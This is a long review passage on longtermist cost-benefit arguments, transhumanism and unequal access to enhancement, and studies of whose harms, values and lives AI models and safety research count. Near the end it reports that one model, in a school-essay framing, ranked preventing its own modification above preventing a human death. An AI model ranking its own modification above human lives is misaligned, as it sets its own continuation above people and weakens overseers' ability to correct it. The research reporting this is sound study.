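Published estimates of the risks over the next century are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Together these give about a 17 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or 1.85 per cent per decade. The average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

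They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, including developing vaccines, monitoring waste water for new germs, and researching AI safety. They expect the package to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. US officials put a value of at least $7 million on saving a life, so the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Even if all the benefit comes at the end of the decade and they discount it by 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

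The least certain number is the 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The figure therefore rests on judgement rather than measurement, though they consider 0.5 points a better estimate. The 10 per cent figure for AI assumed only an even chance of human-level AI by 2120, which now looks very late, so the risk in the coming decade may be higher than they calculated.

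Their argument shows that one can favour a great deal of safety work without caring about anyone unborn. It is less help in weighing the claims of the world's poor, because it compares the package with other American spending, not with foreign aid. On their cautious estimate, the package would save about 5 million people worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, and on their preferred estimate it would save 25 million, at $16,000 each. A malaria programme that saves a life for $5,000 is cheaper than either. But no malaria programme could spend the package's $400 billion at that price, and the best parts of the package would cost much less per life than the average. So rich governments have good reason to pay for both, but a donor who counts only living people has no general reason to move her money from malaria to AI.

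Another limitation is that the method values safety by what people will pay for it, and poor people can pay very little. An analyst using local figures would put a much lower price on a life in Malawi than on one in Ohio. Shulman and Thornley avoid this by calculating for the United States and treating lives saved abroad as an additional reason to act. Their appeal to democracy also protects people unevenly, since an American pensioner can vote against a government that sacrifices her to the far future, but a Malawian who depends on American aid cannot.

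They do leave room for concern about the far future. If longtermists persuaded each American to contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually on refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation. This money would not have to come out of the aid budget.

### A Trojan horse?

Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, doubts that longtermists reached their views through argument alone. Gleiberman calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that its leaders and funders present it as a campaign against global poverty, while their main aim is to steer research and policy on AI and biotechnology. Gleiberman traces the strategy to around 2002, when Hughes urged transhumanists to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly distributed. Others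 began to describe transhumanist projects as charity. Yudkowsky's institute told donors in 2002 that no other small donation was likely to do more good than one that helped bring about superintelligent AI.

Aubrey de Grey, who wants to cure ageing, compared his cause with feeding the starving. He wrote in 2006 that over 100,000 people die every day of causes that hardly ever kill the young, so even if we had to choose, "the arithmetic" of healthy years favoured putting most of our effort into ageing. His calculation has the same weakness as the foundation's. His totals are impressive only if we assume that the research will succeed, and a cure for ageing may never arrive, whereas food reliably keeps a hungry child alive.

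Gleiberman shows that transhumanists were making this kind of argument before effective altruism existed, and that many of their old projects reappeared on longtermist lists, including one from the FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead ran until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in 2022. But a Trojan horse implies deceit, and the evidence fits an innocent explanation just as well. People who began by asking how to do the most good may have met transhumanists who had an answer, and some of them found it convincing. Hughes, too, may have recommended fair distribution because he believed in it.

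The movement's spending is a better test of Gleiberman's charge than its ancestry. When the *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* appeared, members of Giving What We Can had donated over $240 million, mainly to charities working in lower-income countries. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that the whole world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020. The first figure is a total over several years and the second covers a single year, so they don't show the relative shares of spending, and both are out of date. Still, the donations show that the movement sent large sums to poor countries, which is evidence that its concern for the poor is not just a disguise. But ordinary members gave much of this money, whereas the charge concerns leaders and large funders. The charge would be stronger if those funders cut their health grants as they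 expanded their AI grants, and weaker if the AI money was additional.

### Who could afford enhancement

Poor people could also lose out if transhumanists get what they want. In 1997 the biologist Lee Silver imagined a future America divided into the "GenRich", whose families had been adding improved genes for generations, and the "Naturals", who did the low-paid work. Eventually the two groups could no longer have children together. The GenRich would stay on top longer than an ordinary aristocracy, because they really would be more able and could buy still better genes for their children.

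The embryo screening now on sale offers a gain of a few IQ points, far short of this, but its price shows who gets access first. At 2025 prices, someone living on $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, would have to save every cent for five and a half years to afford a $6,000 service and for more than 45 years to afford a $50,000 one. Neither price includes IVF.

Thomas argues that transhumanists tend to discuss enhancement in the abstract, as if such radical changes would make present social conditions irrelevant. Max More and Natasha Vita-More, for example, say that transhumanism needs "inclusivity". Thomas doubts this is possible under advanced capitalism, because both capitalism and transhumanism treat people and things as means to an end. He also distrusts the emphasis on individual choice, which lets others blame people for the results of their choices. If a worker refused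 an enhancement and then lost her job to an enhanced rival, others could tell her that it was her decision.

Hughes's answer is public provision. A national health service could offer an enhancement to everyone, as it offers vaccines, so a cleaner's child would get it as soon as a banker's. This is a good answer to Silver's scenario within a rich democracy, but it does much less for people elsewhere. If Britain paid for every British child's enhancement, the gap between British families would shrink, but the gap between British and Malawian children would grow.

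Allen Buchanan is more hopeful about access in poor countries. He argues that valuable innovations tend to spread, as literacy and mobile phones did, and that governments have an interest in speeding this up because more productive citizens benefit everyone. Early buyers also help pay to develop products that later become cheap. Mobile phones support his case, since they reached hundreds of millions of poor people within a few decades. IVF doesn't, because most people in the poorest countries still cannot afford it, decades after the first IVF baby was born in 1978. Factories can make phones by the million, but every IVF patient needs a clinic, drugs and trained staff. A pill that improved memory might spread as phones did, but embryo selection depends on IVF and would probably spread as slowly, however cheap the genetic test became.

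How much a delay matters depends on what the enhancement does. If rich people become immune to a disease, they stop passing it on, so their neighbours benefit before they can afford the treatment themselves. If rich people become better at competing for university places and jobs, those who have to wait twenty years may lose their chance. Anyone who gives priority to saving the most productive lives because of their ripple effects would then have even more reason to save the enhanced, and people who could not afford enhancement could fall further behind in the queue for ordinary medicine.

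Price is one obstacle, and companies' choices about what to develop are another. Lasting, inherited resistance to malaria would be a real enhancement and would do far more good than three extra IQ points. But the families who need it most have almost nothing to spend, so a company seeking profit will probably work on the IQ points first. Thomas's criticism is most convincing here, because even a very efficient market cannot spread an enhancement that nobody has paid to invent. Hughes's public provision could help if governments funded research as well as treatment, and if some were willing to pay for the health of people in other countries, who cannot vote for them.

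## Whose harms and whose values does AI-safety work count in practice?

Someone who believes that every human life counts equally still has to decide which dangers to study and whose opinions to collect, and those decisions can leave people out. They are easier to check than convictions, because researchers publish papers, companies publish rules for when they will withhold a model, and anyone can question a model.

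### What safety researchers publish

In their November 2026 study *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro examined the papers. They start from Wynter's claim that Western thinkers mistook their own kind of human being for the whole species. They suspect that AI safety repeats this mistake by treating some harms as catastrophes and others, including racism, as mere bias. Unlike Ali, who made a similar argument about existential risk, they state which results would have counted against their view.

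The study covered 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences deal with machine learning or language processing, and three with the ethics of AI. A language model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. "AI ethics" covered research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. "AI safety" covered research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. The third class was work on the reliability of ordinary systems, and the fourth was everything else. A second, more detailed pass removed papers that treated ethics or safety only as a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of that year's papers, to 1,282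 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent, and overtook the number of ethics papers in 2025.

Silva and Oduro drew three predictions from Wynter. The first was that research on racial harm would remain absent from the conferences where safety researchers publish. The prediction would have failed if such research had grown at the mainstream conferences alongside safety research. Of the 254 papers that dealt substantially with race, 55 per cent appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5 per cent of all papers. The four machine-learning conferences, where most safety work appears, published 30 of the 254.

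Their second prediction was that safety researchers would rely on measurements of models and seldom study the people who use a system or are subject to it. The third was that researchers would describe racial harm as an ethical problem rather than a safety problem, even if a safety measure had caused it. Only three of the 254 abstracts described the racial harm in safety terms. Silva and Oduro conclude that all three predictions held.

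| | Safety papers (%) | Ethics papers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3 | 77.8 |
| Use automated measurements | 93.8 | 68.5 |
| Use data from participants | 1.1 | 9.8 |
| Draw on systems in actual use | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Audit a system | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 1.8 |

Only eight safety papers mention race, six of them just as a label in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method for interpreting image generators, and the other draws on Indigenous thought to discuss controlling artificial general intelligence.

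Several teams found that software for removing toxic language, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training can all harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that mistakes someone's ordinary speech for abuse is a failed safety measure. Yet the teams framed and published this work as ethics, which suggests that AI-safety researchers leave the side effects of safety measures to another field.

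### Neglect or a division of labour?

The labels seem good enough to support the main pattern. A second language model from a different company relabelled samples, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.91 for whether an abstract named Black communities and 0.70 for whether it mentioned harm to people. It was only 0.46 for whether ethics or safety was a real goal of the paper, so the totals for each class are less certain. One of the two researchers then reviewed all 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 73 per cent of them. The first model had sometimes missed a phrase such as "dark-skinned patients", so the true number of papers about Black people is somewhat higher than the 77 it found.

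The definition of safety matters more than these errors. Under the instructions, social bias in language models counted as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of advanced systems. Race is therefore scarce in the safety class partly because of how the researchers drew the boundary. Silva and Oduro recognise this and offer three measures that they say don't depend on the classes: how often safety papers mention race, which words researchers use for racial harm, and where they publish. The first measure does depend on the classes, unlike the other two, because someone has to decide what counts as a safety paper before counting how many mention race. The figure of zero in 2,182 is therefore weaker evidence than the three in 254.

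The researchers also read only abstracts, so they missed any discussion of race in the body of a paper. They left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much safety work appears. The sample may omit a lot of this work, since only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Conferences that contain so little about the catastrophes safety researchers talk about most may also be a poor guide to the field's other concerns.

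A division of labour could produce much the same pattern, since researchers can specialise in some harms without dismissing the people who suffer others. Ethics research grew alongside safety research, from 318 papers to 1,213 and from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent of the total. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 to 69, slightly faster than the conferences grew. At the seven mainstream conferences, however, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025.

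This explanation is less reassuring for harms that fall between the two groups, such as those caused by safety filters. The engineers who build a filter need to know whom it silences, but they may never read the conference papers that report it. Still, Silva and Oduro go beyond their evidence when they conclude that whether a harm counts as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's view that digital intelligence replacing us is a more serious threat to humanity than discrimination, which is a judgement about severity. To show that race decides how harms are classified, they would need to compare similarly severe harms to people of different races.

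### When a company must act

The boundary between safety and ethics has practical consequences when companies adopt it. Leading developers publish frameworks that commit them to adding safeguards to a model, or holding it back, if its abilities cross a threshold. The usual thresholds concern biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Drawing on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Silva and Oduro write that most frameworks have no equivalent threshold for discrimination. Under those frameworks, a model that served Black applicants worse in housing or employment would not trigger these measures.

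They name two exceptions. Chip-maker NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, includes harm from "ordinary, non-malicious use", such as discriminatory outcomes.

Companies have reasonable grounds for treating discrimination differently. A model roughly either can or cannot give useful help with a nerve agent, but it might treat applicants fairly in one employer's software and unfairly in another's. Laws against discrimination also apply whatever a company's framework contains. But NVIDIA's rule shows that a company can include discrimination in its framework. A threshold also has an advantage over a general promise of fairness, because it requires somebody to stop and look. How much that protects people depends on how the company measures discrimination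 and how much of it counts as "at scale".

The International AI Safety Report uses a wider definition than the frameworks do. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the spread of AI through society rather than from a single faulty system. Silva and Oduro chose the narrower definition because it is the one that makes companies act. The field has therefore already published a broader idea of safety, and the dispute is about which harms should have consequences for the companies that cause them.

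### Whose opinions the models express

Of the 94 alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed, 91 per cent did not refer to any particular group whose values a model should follow. Agreement between the reviewers on this question was only modest after correcting for chance, so the exact figure is uncertain. In one of the exceptions, a 2022 paper, OpenAI researchers admitted that they had aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

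In a 2023 preprint, *Which Humans?*, Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that a supposedly human-like model mostly resembled people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which researchers compared five GPT models with nationally representative surveys. The models' answers came closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Studies of this kind often use the World Values Survey, which since 1981 has asked people in more than 90 countries about religion, gender roles, democracy and other subjects.

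It is hard to tell how much of a model's answer reflects a value and how much reflects the form of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number instead of a phrase, and these changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. It also asked models to answer as people from 15 countries would. With one standard prompt, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With prompts optimised for the task, they were still nearly twice as far.

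Models may nevertheless contain more knowledge of other cultures than their answers suggest. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how similarly models represent different countries internally and compared this with survey data on 903 pairs of countries. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54. Geographical distance alone gave 0.25, so the models had learned at least as much about cultural similarity as one could infer from a map. But a model can have this knowledge and still give everyone the same advice. If a woman in Cairo and a woman in Stockholm both ask whether to move away from an ageing parent, it may tell both to put their careers first.

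More recent models differ in which regions they favour. Kerche and colleagues put 20.3 million paired questions about places to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, and reported that it favoured the Global North, roughly the rich industrial countries. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated a smaller version of the experiment with five other models and 15 countries. On matters of taste, such as which country has more beautiful people or a more interesting culture, a French, a Chinese and an American model all leaned towards the Global South. All five models leaned further towards the Global North when the researchers asked a bare question than when they asked for an answer to use in a video script. An audit that uses only bare questions may therefore exaggerate a model's preference for rich countries.

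### Ten American lives for one Japanese

The most alarming results concern whose lives models would save. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible events, gave language models two at a time and made them choose the one they preferred. From many such choices the researchers estimated a *utility* for each event, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers it. They treated each utility as uncertain, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

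P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the gap between the two means into a probability. If the means are equal, the probability is one half. The larger models made more consistent choices. Their preferences went round in a circle, with *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, less than 1 per cent of the time.

To compare groups of people, the researchers varied the number of lives saved, *N*, and fitted a curve for each group:

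*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

Two rescues are equally good if their utilities are equal. If the curves for two countries have the same slope *a*, the number of lives in the first country that equals one life in the second is e^((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*). By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the blogger Arctotherium, quotes a fuller ranking by nationality. Nigerians come first, at roughly 20 times the value of Americans, followed by Pakistanis and Indians, while Germans, Britons and Americans come last.

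A simple reading of Wynter would predict the opposite, because a model that had absorbed a hierarchy with the Western middle class at the top should have ranked Americans first. Training may have led the model to favour people in poor countries, but that doesn't explain the gap between Japan and the United States, which are both rich.

The formula also makes a mild preference look large if the number of lives has little effect on a model's choices. If the gap between *b*₂ and *b*₁ is 0.5 and the slope is also 0.5, one life in the second country equals about 2.7 in the first. If the slope is only 0.2, the same gap makes it equal about 12. So a rate of ten to one may mean that nationality strongly affects the model's choices, or that the difference between saving one person and saving ten barely does.

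### Disputes over the method

*Randomness, Not Representation* raises the possibility that the unequal values came from forcing the model to choose. When the paper repeated the comparison of lives on a scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o valued lives equally regardless of nationality. The method used by Mazeika and colleagues partly addresses this objection. They asked each question twice, with the options in both orders, and found that an indifferent model tends to pick the same letter each time. Averaging the two answers then produces a tie, so their method can detect indifference even though the model must choose.

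Both findings can be true. A hospital manager may sincerely say that all patients are equal and still favour some of them when there is only one bed. If a model works the same way, the forced choice would better predict how it behaves under scarcity, while the test with a neutral option would better predict what it says when nothing depends on the answer. Which finding matters more depends on what the model is used for.

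Another difficulty is that the question was which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and a report of a rescue can imply more than the rescue itself. If you read that someone had saved 100 Norwegians from starvation, you would be alarmed to learn that there was a famine in Norway. Someone could therefore prefer to hear of a rescue in a poorer country, where hunger is less surprising, without thinking that Norwegians matter less.

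The original researchers tested whether the results held when they translated or rephrased the questions, added typing errors, or put long passages of computer code before them. GPT-4o's preferences hardly changed. Trhlik and colleagues instead varied the task, asking for a choice as part of a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money that equalled a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Rankings of human lives in different regions shifted more between tasks than rankings in any other category.

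These shifts are too small to turn a typical rate of ten to one into equality, but they undermine the idea that a model places one fixed value on a life. Some of the changes are strange. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was choosing for a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death there. It did so for no region in the news article, the Reddit post or the bare question.

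It is also uncertain whether such preferences affect what models do. The experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) again found that rescues in African countries, Kenya and Eswatini, were among the most favoured outcomes. But the models did not produce better work when an outcome they favoured was at stake, even where the gap between the outcomes was large. This is somewhat reassuring about a model that writes reports, but less so about one that ranks applications for emergency aid, because that task consists of choosing between people.

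A preference for rescuing Nigerians would not refute Wynter's wider complaint either. Many charities have pitied people without asking for their opinions. Similarly, a model could put Kenyans first in a rescue and still answer questions about marriage or old age as an American would.

### Asking more people

Alignment researchers could include more people by asking them, but many ask very few or none. According to Smart and colleagues, only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many people had rated a model's answers. The number of raters was usually below 100, though one project used 13,000. Some researchers replace human raters with other models because people are slow and expensive. Even *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of whether models favour individualism over collectivism, used invented dilemmas and no human annotators, although it drew on the World Values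 Survey.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to correct undesirable preferences in AI models with a simulated citizens' assembly. In a real assembly, organisers choose ordinary people by lot to deliberate on a difficult question. In the simulation, a language model played six citizens for each question, using profiles drawn from US census data. The researchers then trained a smaller model to match the simulated votes. This reduced its political bias, including on questions it had not seen in training.

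This is useful as a technical demonstration but a poor substitute for consultation. No people voted, and all the simulated voters were American. If a company used the method to decide how a model should weigh lives in different countries, simulated Americans would be judging what a Pakistani life was worth. Each voter's profile listed age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status, state and a randomly chosen political party. The profiles did not mention disability, although the census survey behind them asks about it.

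This kind of research can leave out disabled people in other ways. Silva and Oduro coded race but not disability, so their count doesn't show how often safety papers consider it. Mazeika and colleagues compared the well-being of different individuals in quality-adjusted life years, a unit from health economics in which a year in less than full health typically counts for less than a whole year. The unit therefore builds in a judgement about many disabled people's lives that an ethical test ought to examine.

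Value surveys at least contain the answers of real people from many countries, but the choice of countries still matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether telling a model someone's country moves its answers towards those of people there. It uses 101 survey questions in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. But the only French-speaking sample is Canadian, although French is widely spoken in Africa, and Kenya is covered only in English. A model could therefore do well on this test and still misrepresent most Africans.

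Schmer-Galunder has a more basic objection to learning values from recorded choices. At cockfights in Bali, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz saw men bet large sums at even odds on birds that were outmatched. A system that learned only from the bets would conclude that the men were bad at gambling, when they were showing loyalty to their kin and allies. She wants communities to have authority over how others interpret their values. Anthropologists traditionally learn a community's values by living with its members for one to three years, which she admits is impractical for AI developers. Asking Balinese reviewers to correct a model's interpretation would be much quicker, and it would address the part of Wynter's complaint that concerns who writes the standard.

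Moving safety research to other parts of the world would bring in more of these people, but it may not change what the research studies. Silva and Oduro note that the field's own research agendas use the narrow definition of safety, and one of the two they cite is the Singapore Consensus of 2025. Chinese researchers have trained a model on their country's laws and moral texts. This replaces one set of official values with another, and may not represent dissenting or minority Chinese citizens any better. Including someone new did change the question in the case of *Whose Safety?* Silva, who works in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, did most of the research for it on a fellowship from the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics. The only paper in the sample that both named Black communities and described racial harm in terms of safety used the history of community road-safety campaigns as its model, and it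 appeared at an ethics conference.

### Does concern for machines come at people's expense?

Some ethicists worry about harm to AI systems as well as harm from them. Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, argue that concern for the systems can draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. Their examples include COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, which wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Another is an Amazon recruiting tool that learned to mark down applicants from women's colleges. They also invoke Wynter to argue that the people whom algorithms harm most are often those whom Western thinkers had already left out of their idea of the human, and that ethicists exclude these people a second time when they debate the rights of imaginary machines.

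They think precaution should begin with people, because we know that biased software harms people but don't know whether any machine can suffer. They do not oppose philosophical work on machine minds.

Their statistics do not fit their case well. They found similar numbers of publications on robot rights and the moral status of machines (9,694) and on reducing algorithmic bias (8,769). But the research on bias had about three times as many grants per publication (0.43 against 0.14) and more than seven times as many policy documents per publication (0.103 against 0.014). If concern for machines were taking money or official attention from harmed people, one would expect the reverse.

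Karthikeyan and Boudourides define the blind spot as equal publication but unequal funding, a "structural misalignment" between what scholars write and what institutions do. This definition is strange because the institutions are favouring the problem that the two researchers consider more urgent. Elsewhere they say that research on harm to people remains "comparatively underfunded", which their own figures contradict. It may still be underfunded relative to the size of the harm, but showing this would require an estimate of the harm rather than a comparison with robot rights. The funding gap did narrow in the last year they studied, because grants for work on bias had fallen from their peak.

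They also state that their results do not imply a "zero-sum" contest, in which attention to one subject must reduce attention to the other. This is right about moral status, since, as Bostrom argued against Fukuyama, one being can gain it without another losing any. But time and money are limited, and a parliamentary committee that spends its only free afternoon on robot rights cannot spend it on welfare software. How much time and money is needed depends on the measure. Anthropic's rule against gratuitous cruelty to its models probably takes very little of either, whereas giving AI systems legal rights could occupy courts for years.

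Silva and Oduro's survey gives little evidence that work on machine welfare is displacing other topics in safety research. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found, only one was mainly about the welfare of AI.
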